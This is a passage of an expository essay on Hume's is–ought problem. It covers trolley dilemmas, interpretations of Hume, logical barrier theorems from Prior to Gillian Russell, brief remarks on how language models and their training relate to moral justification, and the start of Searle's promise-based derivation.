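# Deriving "ought" from "is" in human moral reasoning and in machines

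## Factual claims, moral claims and the question Hume raised

The is–ought problem is the question of how a claim about what someone ought to do can follow from claims about what is the case. Its best-known statement is a paragraph in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Philosophers have mostly treated it as a problem about logic. Psychologists study how people get from facts to an "ought", which they usually do quickly and without noticing, and researchers in artificial intelligence now ask whether a machine can do the same.

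The trolley case is a convenient example. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put one version to 70,000 people online. A man beside a railway line sees an empty runaway boxcar moving fast enough to kill anyone it hits. Five people are on the main track and one is on a side track. The boxcar will hit the five unless he flips a switch, in which case it will hit the one.

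That description contains no "ought", "right" or "wrong". "Should" appeared only in the accompanying question, which asked what the man should do. On average across countries, 81% chose the switch. These were volunteers on a popular website, and of the roughly 20,000 who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, three quarters were men and three quarters were under 32, so the figure cannot be taken as representative of people in general. Philosophers who posed the case earlier met even less dissent. Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, introduced it with the driver of a runaway tram and assumed that we say "without hesitation" that he should steer towards the one person. In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) reports that everyone she asked about the driver agreed that he may turn, though only some thought that he must.

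Thomson then changed the facts. A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs, and a healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up and refuses to donate. Everybody said the surgeon must not cut him up, although here too one death would save five. So the verdict depends on the facts, and readers get from one to the other easily, but it is much harder to say what justifies that step.

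### Kinds of "ought"

A descriptive statement is a claim only about how things are, were or will be. A normative statement is a claim that something ought to be done, may be done, or is good or bad. The word "ought" does not reliably show that a statement is normative. For example, "The streets ought to be wet because it is raining", from Quintelier and Zijlstra (2014), *How (not) to argue about is/ought inferences in the cognitive sciences*, is a prediction. If the streets are dry, someone was mistaken about the weather, but nobody acted wrongly.

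Quintelier and Zijlstra contrast it with "If you do not want to get wet, you ought to carry an umbrella", which they class as deontic (concerning obligation, permission or prohibition) because it prescribes something. The prescription is rather thin, since it mostly states that umbrellas keep rain off and doesn't apply to anyone who doesn't mind the rain. In this means-to-an-end sense, a poisoner whose victim recovers can correctly think "I ought to have used more".

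Other "oughts" come from conventions. A chess player in check ought to move the king, block the attack or take the attacking piece, as anyone can confirm by looking up the rules, but those rules bind only people who are playing chess. A moral "ought", as most people use the word, binds people whether or not they accept it. The man at the switch can't escape it by saying that he doesn't care about the five or never agreed to any rules. Philosophers dispute whether anything really has that sort of authority, but this is the "ought" that is hard to derive from an "is", and the one Hume had in mind. Hsueh Qu's *Laying Down Hume's Law* defends a reading of Hume on which a moral judgment also moves the person who makes it. On that reading, someone who recites "murdering is wrong" in the tone of "the floor is creaky" has not made a moral judgment.

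Reports of norms are easily mistaken for moral claims. "People here think you should tip" contains the word "should", but it is a descriptive statement. A survey could settle whether it is true, and a visitor could accept the result and still deny that anyone should tip. Similarly, the finding that 81% chose the switch is a fact about visitors to a website, and a reader can accept it and consistently hold that those visitors chose wrongly.

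Qu considers a proposal that we might derive moral principles from facts about how people use the word "vice", which would treat widespread agreement as evidence of what is right. The reply is that this assumes people generally get morality right, which is itself a moral claim.

Research on machines has the same ambiguity. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment that asked language models three separate questions about an observer who could report someone: whether reporting is right, whether people do report, and whether the model itself would. The study rightly separates these questions, but it labels the one about rightness an "injunctive norm". Psychologists use that term for what a group approves or disapproves of, and "descriptive norm" for what the group commonly does. What a group approves of is a matter of fact. The answer "she should report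 him" might be a moral verdict or a summary of what most people would approve, and a researcher can't tell which from the wording alone.

### Hume's paragraph and its two readings

Hume's paragraph closes a section that argues against philosophers who thought reason alone could discover right and wrong. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* identifies three of them. Samuel Clarke compared accepting clear moral truths to accepting the truths of geometry. John Locke thought morality was as open to proof as mathematics, and gave "Where there is no property there is no injustice" as an example. William Wollaston held that wrong acts are a kind of false statement, so a thief who uses stolen goods as his own in effect declares that they are his.

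Hume gives several arguments against the moral rationalists. He argues that moral opinions move people to act, while reason by itself moves nobody. He also imagines an oak whose seed grows into a sapling that overtops and kills it. The sapling has the same relation to the oak as a murderous child has to a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling, so the wickedness can't consist in the relation that reason detects. He adds that if you examine a wilful murder, you will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but the vice "entirely escapes you" until you look inward and notice your own disapproval.

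Hume's famous observation is that every moral system he has met begins with the existence of God or remarks on human affairs, in sentences joined by "is" and "is not", then suddenly switches to sentences that all contain "ought" or "ought not". Because the new word expresses "some new relation or affirmation", the writer must explain what "seems altogether inconceivable", how this relation can be deduced from others entirely different from it. Hume adds that attention to this point "would subvert all the vulgar systems of morality".

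Qu sorts the interpretations into two camps. According to "Hume's Law", the paragraph rules out any legitimate inference from "is" alone to "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* calls this the dominant twentieth-century interpretation. According to "Hume's Challenge", the paragraph demands an explanation of the missing step, which Hume thought he could provide. This interpretation became popular in 1959, when Alasdair MacIntyre pointed out that Hume himself moves freely from facts to moral verdicts. For instance, Hume condemns the "monkish virtues", such as celibacy, fasting and penance, as vices because they are harmful and disagreeable to the people who have them and to others.

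Hume writes only that the deduction "seems" inconceivable and that a reason "should be given", and this mild wording seems to favour the challenge. Qu is not persuaded, because Hume is just as polite about induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, where he invites opponents to produce their reasoning and plainly believes that they have none. "Subvert" would also be an odd word for a request to fill a gap.

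Qu thinks Hume's argument about the monkish virtues relies on an unspoken premise that any qualities harmful and disagreeable to their possessor and to others are vices. Hume states similar principles just before it. With this premise, the argument derives a moral conclusion from a fact and a moral principle, which the ban on deriving "ought" from "is" allows. This seems the better account of the example, but it raises the question of where the principle comes from. Qu accepts that some moral claims may have to be basic, with no further justification.

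People who accept the ban still disagree about how much it forbids. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, takes it to cover logic alone. Eighteenth-century logicians taught that a valid argument can have nothing in its conclusion that is not already in its premises, which would explain why Hume felt no need to argue the point. Read this way, the ban leaves room for definitions. "Fritz is a bachelor" yields "Fritz has no wife" once we add what "bachelor" means, and if "vice" had a comparable definition in factual terms, facts plus the definition would yield moral conclusions. Pigden thinks Hume had one, in terms of what an unbiased spectator would approve of. (G. E. Moore later argued that no such definition is possible, and called the attempt the naturalistic fallacy.)

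Qu, by contrast, argues that Hume's ban extends to arguments that make their conclusions merely probable, because "deduction" in Hume's day meant argument of any kind. Hume also concludes that reason does not perceive vice and virtue. He could hardly establish this by ruling out strict proofs alone, since he counts probable reasoning as reason too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another reading, in which Hume's point is about how we first acquire moral ideas. On this reading, acquiring them requires feeling, but a person who already has them can reach particular verdicts from facts about how character traits affect observers' feelings.

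"Hume's law" now usually means the thesis that no set of purely descriptive premises entails a normative conclusion. Logicians have found that the thesis needs careful wording, but one can defend or attack it without relying on scholarship about what Hume meant.

### Bridge premises

A bridge premise links a fact to a norm, such as "one ought to prevent suffering when one can". Adding one can make an invalid argument valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. But the argument is sound only if its premises, including the bridge premise, are true. Quintelier and Zijlstra give an example. The statement "more intelligent people reason in this way" implies nothing about how we ought to reason. If we add the premise "if more intelligent people reason in some way, we ought to reason in that way too", it follows that we ought to reason as they do, but nobody has to accept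 that premise.

In the boxcar case, given the premise that one ought to do whatever leaves the fewest people dead, the man ought to flip the switch. But the same premise implies that the surgeon ought to cut up the young man.

Foot proposed, more carefully, that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few as possible, whereas someone who kills a man for his organs injures one person in order to help others. Thomson replied with the case of a bystander standing by a switch. He injures nobody if he leaves it alone, so if killing one is worse than letting five die, he must not touch it. Thomson thought it clear that he may. The man in the boxcar story is also a bystander of this kind. People seem to be much surer of the verdict than of any premise that would imply it.

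Hume made the same demand of Wollaston. He wrote that he would grant that all immorality is a kind of falsehood, provided someone gave him a plausible reason why falsehood is immoral.

AI agents can now have this exchange among themselves. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), agents defended rival philosophical positions before an adjudicator. One agent tried to close the gap between "is" and "ought" with the premise that practices aligned with an essential structure of lived experience are justified. The adjudicator ruled that such a premise rescues the argument's validity only if it is itself well justified. Strictly, this is a mistake, because even an unjustified premise can make an argument valid; its justification bears on whether to accept the conclusion. The adjudicator upheld is–ought objections in nearly every case, against all three positions.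 This is roughly what one would expect, since few moral theories prove the premises that link their factual claims to their moral conclusions.

### Three questions about one step

Three questions are easy to confuse here, though answering one may not answer the others. The first is whether the conclusion that the man should flip the switch follows from the description. The second is how people actually get from the description to the conclusion. The third is whether a machine can get there without its designers writing every rule in advance.

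People constantly draw conclusions that their premises do not entail. If something looks red, you take it to be red, but you change your mind if you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. Philosophers call this a defeasible inference, meaning one that is reasonable but may have to be withdrawn when new information arrives. Quintelier and Zijlstra argue that cognitive scientists who move from how people reason to how they ought to reason are making defeasible inferences, so an objection to deductions does not apply to them. This defence depends on Hume's ban covering only deductions, and Qu argues that it covers probable arguments too. The moral inference also differs from the one about colour. Looking red is good evidence of being red because most things that look red are red, and we have other ways to check. It is not obvious how we could check the inference from "most people approve of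 it" to "it is right".

A complete psychology of the trolley verdict would explain why most people choose the switch, but not whether they are right to. It would also be hard to produce. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* examines Mikhail's theory, which models moral judgment on Chomsky's account of grammar. It argues that the mental processes in such a theory must generate the "ought" that appears in the intuition, and that Mikhail has not shown that his do. Psychologists therefore also have to account for the "ought", though they can do so with causes, where a logician would need premises.

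A machine's agreement with human judgment does not show that its moral judgments are justified. A lookup table of survey results would match human verdicts on every case in the table but do nothing to justify them.

### Language models and hard-coded rules

Most of the machines that researchers now test on moral cases are language models. A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers train it by showing it enormous amounts of text and adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that it gives higher probability to whatever came next. The result is a base model, which continues text.

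Developers then train it further to get an aligned model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In Constitutional AI, developers write principles and train the model to give answers that fit them.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Hume's law to all of this. A preference record shows which answer someone picked, and a score against a written principle shows whether the output matched the instruction. Both are descriptive, and more of the same data won't reveal what anyone ought to have picked. Developers could assume a moral framework, for example that human values take the form of a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), and use the data to fill in the numbers. The paper argues that this only moves the gap between "is" and "ought", because choosing a framework is already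 a normative commitment. That seems right as a point about justification, though it does not stop a model from producing the verdict about the boxcar.

A hard-coded rule is a moral rule that designers write into a system, rather than one the system arrives at from data or reasoning. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) describes both approaches. A programmer who wants a Kantian machine has to hard-code abstract principles as logical constraints and rules. A programmer inspired by virtue ethics might instead build in priors, which are starting assumptions that steer what the system learns towards stable good traits without fixing its verdict on each case.

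Constitutional AI falls somewhere in between. The developers write the principles, but these may not mention boxcars, so the model has to work out how they apply to the case. Even a base model, which gets no moral rules from its designers, learns from text full of claims about what people ought to do, including many arguments about trolley problems, so it does not start from bare facts.

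## Whether a moral conclusion can follow logically from facts alone

Hume's law is the claim that descriptive premises alone never entail a normative conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion when they cannot all be true while the conclusion is false, so a single valid argument from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion would refute the law. The boxcar story seems to fit the law. You can believe every word of the story and still deny, without contradicting yourself, that the man ought to flip the switch, even if your denial is wrong.

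The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended the law in a 1949 book, but in 1960 he published what looks like a proof that it is false.

### Prior's dilemma

The examples in Prior's paper *The Autonomy of Ethics* are almost silly. *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (Pigden, 1989) gives a simplified version, which starts from the premise "Tea-drinking is common in England" and draws an "either–or" conclusion: either that premise is true, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The conclusion follows because an "either–or" sentence is true if at least one of its halves is true.

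Write p for "tea-drinking is common in England", q for "all New Zealanders are shot" and O for "it ought to be the case that". The sign ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ⊨ means "entails". The argument is then:

p ⊨ p ∨ Oq

Prior asks whether the mixed sentence p ∨ Oq is normative. If it is, a descriptive premise has just entailed a normative conclusion, and the law is false. If it is descriptive, we can use it as a premise, together with the descriptive sentence ¬p ("tea-drinking is not common in England"):

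p ∨ Oq, ¬p ⊨ Oq

When one half of an "either–or" sentence is false, the other half must be true, so it follows that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. That conclusion is normative, so the law is false in this case too. The second argument has a false premise, but that doesn't matter, because the law is about which conclusions follow from which premises.

Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, recounts Prior's answer to the natural objection that the mixed sentence isn't really moral because the part about New Zealanders is padding. The same sentence also follows from "Anyone who does what is not common in England ought to be shot" and "All New Zealanders drink tea", and there the part about New Zealanders does matter morally. So we can't simply dismiss the sentence as non-moral.

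One can also reject one of the two logical steps. Beall (2011) rejects the first in *A neglected reply to Prior's dilemma*. Suppose that "ought" sentences are sometimes neither true nor false, and that a compound sentence is neither whenever one of its parts is. Then p can be true while p ∨ Oq is not, so the step from p to p ∨ Oq is invalid. This blocks Prior's argument, but only for people willing to give up that rule for sentences containing "ought" while relying on it everywhere else.

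Logicians who want premises to be relevant to conclusions sometimes reject the second step instead. Humberstone's *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024) gives a variant of the dilemma that doesn't use that step. Suppose p ∨ Oq is descriptive, and that the negation of a descriptive sentence is always descriptive. Then ¬(p ∨ Oq) is descriptive. It entails ¬Oq, so if the law holds, ¬Oq is descriptive, and so is its negation ¬¬Oq. But ¬¬Oq entails Oq, which is normative.

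### Replacing the moral words

Pigden's repair starts from a parallel to Prior's argument that contains no moral terms. If tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Nobody would take this to show that zoological conclusions can be derived from facts about tea. The inference stays valid if "hedgehogs" is replaced in the conclusion with any other word of the same grammatical type, so its validity doesn't depend on that word. The same is true of "ought to be shot" in Prior's version.

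Pigden calls a word vacuous relative to a valid inference if replacing it with any other word of the same grammatical type leaves the inference valid. He proves that this holds for any non-logical word that appears in the conclusion but not in the premises. Suppose the word is "hedgehog", and reinterpret it to mean "teapot". The premises don't contain the word, so if they were true before, they still are. A valid argument is valid however we interpret its non-logical words, so the conclusion must then be true as well. The argument is therefore still valid with "teapot" in place of "hedgehog".

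Whether "ought" is vacuous depends on the inference, so Prior's point that the disjunction can be useful is no objection. "Ought" is vacuous in p ∨ Oq when the sentence is inferred from p. It isn't vacuous when the sentence is inferred from a premise about who ought to be shot, but that premise already contains "ought". So does the premise p ∨ Oq in the second horn of the dilemma.

Prior had considered vacuity and thought that another of his examples escaped it: undertakers are church officers, so if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. The argument fails if only one of the two "oughts" is replaced. Pigden answers by replacing both at once, which gives "if church officers are hedgehogs, undertakers are hedgehogs", and this still follows.

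On this account Hume's law is true but unremarkable, because the same law holds for words like "hedgehog". The proof also has a serious limitation, which is that it covers only words we are free to reinterpret, and logical words such as "not" and "all" are not among them. Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, treats "ought" as a logical word with laws of its own. One standard law is that whatever ought to be the case is permissible. As a law of logic, it follows from any premise, including the one about tea. Its moral words also make a difference, because replacing "permissible" with "forbidden" produces a statement that is not a law.

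Pigden therefore has to deny that "ought" has any logic of its own. He argues that the supposed laws are disputed moral claims. Some moralities allow tragic situations in which a person both ought and ought not to do something, and the law about permissibility rules these out. Anyone who accepts that law can add it as a premise, where other people can see it and object.

Gerhard Schurz's book *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997) offers a repair that keeps deontic logic. Schurz leaves the operator O ("ought") in place and replaces whatever is inside its scope. Pigden's (2025) review of Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) illustrates this with the first tea argument, which remains valid if we say that New Zealanders ought to be "praised pampered and preserved" instead of shot. If an argument remains valid under any such replacement, its conclusion gives no guidance about what to do.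 Schurz proves that this is the case whenever descriptive premises entail a conclusion containing "ought".

The proof works only for logics that have no bridge principles among their axioms. Here a bridge principle is a bridge premise treated as a law of logic, such as "if q ought to be the case, then q is possible". With that axiom, "q is impossible" entails "it is not the case that q ought to be". But the conclusion no longer follows if q is replaced in it by another statement, because the impossibility of q implies nothing about whether some other thing ought to be the case. Schurz (1997) offers weaker versions of the law for logics with such axioms in *Weakened Versions of Hume's Thesis in a.d.1-Logics with Bridge Principles*, a chapter of the same book.

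In *Is, Ought, and Cut*, Gratzl and Pavlović (2023) use a different technique, analysing the structure of formal proofs. They show that, in a range of deontic logics, no purely normative conclusion follows non-trivially from purely descriptive premises. This result does not cover mixed sentences like Prior's, because they are not purely normative.

### Changing the norms and keeping the facts

In *Barriers to Implication*, Restall and Gillian Russell (2010) compare Hume's law with other laws of the same form. Bertrand Russell held that particular claims alone never entail a general one, and philosophers have also said that claims about the past don't entail claims about the future. Prior's trick works equally well against these laws. For example, the particular claim that G. E. Moore belonged to the Apostles, a Cambridge society, entails that either Moore was an Apostle or all the Cambridge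 spies were. Few people would give up Bertrand Russell's law over this. It seems more likely that all these laws are roughly right and need better wording.

The law holds for general claims because adding people to a story can make a general claim false while leaving a particular one true. "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" stays true however many other spies we add, but "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" becomes false once we add Blunt, who stayed in Britain. The particular claim therefore cannot guarantee the general one.

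For Hume's law, the change is in the norms. Logicians represent this with a model containing a set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be), with one marked as actual and some marked as morally ideal. "q ought to be the case" is true if q holds in every ideal world. If we change which worlds are marked as ideal and nothing else, tea-drinking remains as common as it was, but "all New Zealanders ought to be shot" can change from true to false.

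Restall and Russell called a sentence descriptive if changing the norms can never turn it from true to false. They called it normative if, in every model where it is true, some such change would make it false. The permitted changes include adding possible worlds. Prior's mixed sentence is neither descriptive nor normative, because it is true whatever the norms are when tea-drinking is common, but its truth depends on them when tea-drinking is rare. Restall and Russell therefore escape the dilemma by denying that every sentence must be one or the other.

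Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objects that the escape exempts too many sentences. "Every citizen ought to vote" also counts as neither descriptive nor normative, because in a model without citizens it is true whatever the norms are. Yet it is clearly a moral claim, so a version of Hume's law that does not cover it is too weak.

Singer evaluates each sentence at a pair consisting of a possible world and a complete set of norms. A sentence is norm-invariant if, whenever it is true at a world with one set of norms, it is true at that world with every other set. Singer counts norm-invariant sentences as descriptive. "Every citizen ought to vote" is not norm-invariant, so it counts as normative. Singer's theorem is that if consistent, norm-invariant premises entail a conclusion, then the premises and conclusion together are still norm-invariant,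 because the conclusion excludes nothing that the premises had not already excluded, and the premises excluded no norms.

Suppose Rachel is undecided about whether she ought to give to charity. Her state of mind includes some norms that call for giving and others that permit her not to. A valid argument from facts she already accepts rules out neither set of norms, so she stays undecided. A new fact, such as that the charity saves lives, might settle the matter, but only if she already accepts the bridge premise that she ought to give if the charity saves lives.

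Singer's theorem also deals with a case that Gillian Russell credits to Gideon Rosen. Let "to flurg" mean doing something that one ought not to do in front of children. "Lauren is in front of children" then entails "Lauren ought not to flurg." This conclusion holds on every set of norms, even though it looks like a prohibition derived from a fact, because which acts count as flurging depends on the norms. Lauren therefore can't learn from it whether she may swear.

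Russell (2022), in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, changes the 2010 definition in a similar direction. A sentence is normative if it is true in at least one model where a different choice of ideal worlds (Russell's "superb" worlds) would make it false. All other sentences are descriptive. "Every citizen ought to vote" and Prior's mixed sentence are both normative. Logical truths such as "shoplifting is permissible or it is not" are descriptive because nothing can make them false.

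With these definitions the first tea argument really does go from a descriptive premise to a normative conclusion, so the law needs an exception. Russell finds the model for it in sentences containing "I". Knowing every fact in the world that one can state without "I" or "here" does not in general tell you who or where you are. Yet "everyone is mortal" entails "I am mortal", because if the premise is true, it makes no difference who is speaking. The limited barrier theorem has the corresponding form:

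Descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if the conclusion is true in every model of the premises and remains true there whichever worlds are chosen as superb.

To prove it, suppose the exception does not apply. Then there is a model of the premises in which some choice of superb worlds makes the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they stay true under that choice, and the conclusion therefore does not follow from them.

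The exception applies to the first tea argument because, once tea-drinking is common, no change of norms can make "p ∨ Oq" false. In the second argument, the premises "p ∨ Oq" and "¬p" are not descriptive as a set. When both are true, "p ∨ Oq" is true only because Oq is, and a change of norms can make Oq false.

The theorem makes fairly few assumptions. At least one world must be superb, every superb world must be possible, and any non-empty set of possible worlds can be the superb ones. Logicians who dislike Russell's deontic logic can use another, because the general theorem requires only a set of models and a relation of change between them. However, changing the models may change which sentences count as normative.

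The theorem's exception covers every valid argument from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion. If we change which worlds count as superb, the premises of such an argument stay true because they are descriptive, and the conclusion stays true because it follows from them. As a prohibition, the theorem is therefore trivial, since it rules out no valid argument of this kind. Its useful content is that when facts do entail a normative sentence, that sentence holds on every choice of norms wherever those facts hold. This is very close to Singer's result. In a passage that Humberstone quotes, Russell answers the charge of triviality by pointing out that Hume's law was never supposed to be "an esoteric mathematical view".

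### "Ought" implies "can"

The tea argument is a trick, and most people sense this before they can explain it. An example from George Mavrodes, published in 1964, is harder to dismiss. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". A man a hundred miles away can't pull a drowning child out of a pond, so it is not the case that he ought to. With ◇ for "it is possible that", the principle and its reverse are:

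Oq ⊨ ◇q

¬◇q ⊨ ¬Oq

The second line has a premise about what is possible and a conclusion about obligation. Russell thinks we can't dismiss this conclusion by saying that "it is not the case that he ought to" only denies a moral claim and makes none, because related principles have no "not" in them. For instance, by the same reasoning, whatever is necessary is permissible.

Vranas used a similar example to object to Restall and Russell. If q is necessary, it is true in every possible world, and so in every ideal one, which makes q obligatory. For example, two and two necessarily make four, so they ought to make four. Restall and Russell's 2010 proof covers a language without a word for "necessary", and their version of the law is false once that word is added. Vranas reports that Gillian Russell suggested, in conversation, that some ideal worlds might not be possible. Vranas found that implausible,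 and Russell's 2022 logic requires every superb world to be possible.

These arguments are valid and harmless under both the 2022 theorem and Singer's. No choice of ideal worlds makes q obligatory if nothing anyone could do would bring q about, and every choice makes q obligatory if q is bound to happen. Beall's third truth value doesn't help here, since a sentence that is true in every possible world is true in every ideal one, and Beall's rule then makes the corresponding "ought" plainly true. Schurz treats "ought implies can" as a bridge principle, so the main result doesn't cover a logic that contains it.

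Pigden denies that "ought implies can" is a principle of logic, and offers Martin Luther as a counterexample. Luther held that every human act is necessary because God necessarily foreknows everything, and that divine law forbids some of these acts. On his view, then, people ought to avoid sins that they cannot avoid. Pigden doesn't find this sensible, but thinks it absurd to say that Luther contradicted himself. The example also shows that "whatever is necessary is obligatory" isn't always harmless, since combined with Luther's view of necessity it implies that every sin ought to happen.

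Russell replies that Pigden's notion of logic is too narrow, because it would also prevent us from inferring that something is possible from the fact that it happens, which nobody in this debate means to forbid. Both positions seem tenable. If "ought implies can" is a law of logic, facts about ability entail some conclusions about what people are not obliged to do. If it is a moral principle, those facts entail such conclusions only when combined with it. Either way, they don't entail that the man at the switch, who can flip it or leave it alone, ought to do one or the other.

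### Objections to the definitions

Woods and Maguire (2017), in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, criticize how Singer, and Restall and Russell (2010), sort sentences into ethical and descriptive, but do not dispute the proofs. They point out that one could pair each possible world with a favourite octopus instead of a set of norms, and prove in the same way that premises independent of the octopus never entail a conclusion that depends on it. Such a theorem is about ethics only if the definitions correctly pick out the ethical sentences.

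Critics argue that, on several serious views, definitions such as Singer's fail to separate moral claims from descriptive ones. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, for example, hold that some moral claims are conceptual truths, such as the claim that it is wrong to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you. If so, the claim is true under every possible set of norms, and Singer's definition classes it as descriptive. Together with the fact that Bob has merely inconvenienced you, it implies that torturing Bob is wrong, and this conclusion must count as descriptive too.

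Other views lead to the opposite mistake, in which the definition counts a factual claim as ethical. Suppose that norms consist in how people behave and what they say about behaviour. If people in a world avoid stealing and condemn it, the norms of that world cannot permit stealing. The report that people avoid and condemn stealing is then incompatible with some sets of norms, so the definition counts it as an ethical claim, although a survey could establish it. The same happens on John Searle's view that saying certain words is enough to put a speaker under an obligation.

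Russell's 2022 theorem is open to the same complaint, since it lets any non-empty set of possible worlds count as the superb ones, including worlds full of torture. A defender can reply that logic doesn't hold the meaning of "wrong" fixed, just as it doesn't for "hedgehog". Woods and Maguire grant that there is a gap in this purely logical sense but find it uninteresting, because so many other kinds of word have one. Pigden said almost exactly the same thing in 1989, using hedgehogs as his example where they use octopuses. Woods and Maguire have no substantive complaint about Pigden's or Schurz's results, which take no stand on which sentences are ethical, but they think those results don't capture everything people have meant by Hume's law.

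Humberstone objects that Russell has changed the subject. Prior's dilemma was about sorting individual sentences into two groups so that no consistent set from the first entails anything in the second. Russell's book instead sorts whole sets of premises and adds an exception. Humberstone thinks Russell is conceding that Prior was right and looking for a different law in the same spirit. That seems a fair description, but it needn't be a criticism of the new law, because if no two-way sorting of sentences can do what people wanted from Hume's law, they have to want something slightly different.

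Humberstone also discusses an alternative by Toomas Karmo, who starts from the fact that Prior's two tea arguments can't both be sound, because the first requires tea-drinking to be common in England and the second requires it not to be. Karmo counts a sentence as ethical if its truth depends on the norms, given the facts of the actual world. Because tea-drinking is common in England, Prior's mixed sentence is true on any norms, so it is not ethical in our world. Karmo claims that no sound argument leads from non-ethical premises to an ethical conclusion. Russell objects that this makes a sentence's status depend on how common tea-drinking is in England, when it should depend on the sentence's meaning.

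One of Karmo's examples is an argument with two premises, that everything Alfie says is true and that Alfie says everyone ought to be sincere. It concludes that everyone ought to be sincere. The second premise only reports what Alfie says. The first depends on the norms when Alfie has said this, even though it looks like a factual claim about his reliability, because "everything Alfie says is true" can then be true only if everyone ought to be sincere. People who take their morals from a parent, a scripture or an opinion poll rely on a premise like the first.

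### What a proved law rules out

If the man flips the switch in every superb world, then "he ought to flip the switch" is true. If we choose different superb worlds, in which he leaves it alone, the sentence becomes false, even though the facts about the boxcar, the five people and the one person haven't changed. The description of the case therefore doesn't entail the verdict. Adding more facts doesn't change this, as long as they leave both actions possible and don't depend on the norms, because the theorem allows any number of premises. It rules out any proof that starts from such facts and ends with a verdict that is false under some norms.

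If moral conclusions don't follow logically from facts alone, that doesn't show that moral claims merely express feelings or that none of them is true. Pigden's 2025 review of Russell's book makes this point by comparing moral claims with claims about the future. Claims about the past don't entail claims about the future, for essentially the same reason, but nobody infers that claims about the future lack a truth value.

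The review also considers supervenience, the thesis that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ factually. If that is right, the complete facts about the boxcar may guarantee what the man ought to do. Pigden answers that the sentence linking those facts to that duty would still not be a truth of logic, so the law still holds. Woods and Maguire note that a strong form of supervenience, if built into the models, would disrupt Singer's classification of sentences. These two points are compatible. Facts might determine the moral truth even if we can't derive it from them by logic alone, and the proofs only concern what logic can derive.

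The law does not rule out defeasible inference either, because it concerns only entailment. A single case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false refutes an entailment, and Russell's proof works by finding such a case. A defeasible inference allows for such cases. Today's pressure readings cannot entail that it will rain tomorrow, because of the barrier between past and future, but no one thinks a forecast based on them unreasonable for that reason.

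Singer says that the proof depends on deduction adding nothing to the premises, and doubts that any general law could cover reasoning that does add something. For example, one could invent rules of inference that lead from "snow is white" to "Rachel ought to donate to charity". Such rules would be absurd, but not because of Hume's law, which is about entailment. Someone who hears that five people will die and concludes that the man should flip the switch may be reasoning well or badly, and we have to examine the kind of inference they are making to find out which.

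## Four attempted derivations: promises, functions, goals and agency

Proofs like Pigden's leave open whether some factual words have an "ought" built into their meaning. Perhaps "Jones promised to pay" entails "Jones ought to pay" in the way that "Fritz is a bachelor" entails "Fritz has no wife". Pigden uses "semantic autonomy" for the thesis that moral conclusions don't follow from facts even with the help of definitions. This thesis is stronger than Hume's law, and Pigden considers it much more debatable.

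Philosophers have tried to refute the claim that no "ought" follows from an "is", or to get around it, by starting from what a promise is, what a thing is for, what someone wants, or the mere fact that someone acts.

### Promises

The best-known attempt concerns a man called Jones. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, sets out five statements, roughly as follows:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
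2. Jones promised to pay Smith.
3. Jones took on an obligation to pay.
4. Jones has an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

Statement 1 is plainly factual. The "ought" in statement 5 doesn't depend on what Jones wants. Searle fills the gaps with extra premises, each of which he takes to be a fact or a tautology (a statement true by definition).

Searle gets from the words to the promise by adding the fact that, in English, saying these words in the right circumstances is making a promise. Jones and Smith must both be conscious and speak English, and Jones must be speaking seriously, not drugged, hypnotized, joking or acting in a play. We can check all this without making any moral judgment. To get from the promise to the obligation, Searle relies on the definition of a promise as an act of taking on an obligation, which is how "I promise to come" differs from "I intend to come".

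The last two steps need more care, because Smith might release Jones, or Jones might have a prior obligation that overrides this one. Searle therefore adds the premise that other things are equal. Given that premise, he thinks it is tautological that people have the obligations they have taken on and that they ought to do what they are obligated to do.

Thomson and Thomson (1969), in *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'*, attack these last two steps. As Pigden reconstructs the objection, other things are equal only if there is no good reason for Jones not to pay, such as a needy relative whom only this money could save. Saying that there is no such reason looks like a moral judgment. Searle had already answered in his paper that the condition holds unless somebody can give a reason against paying, and often nobody can. If that fails, Searle would move the condition into the conclusion, which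 becomes "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden agrees that this is still a substantive moral claim. The Thomsons' objection therefore weakens the conclusion without blocking the derivation, and the more serious disagreement is about promising itself.

Searle's account of promising relies on a distinction between brute facts, which hold whether or not people have institutions, and institutional facts, which depend on institutions. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle, 2003), Barry Smith gives the existence of the planet Earth as an example of a brute fact and the existence of Utah as an example of an institutional fact.

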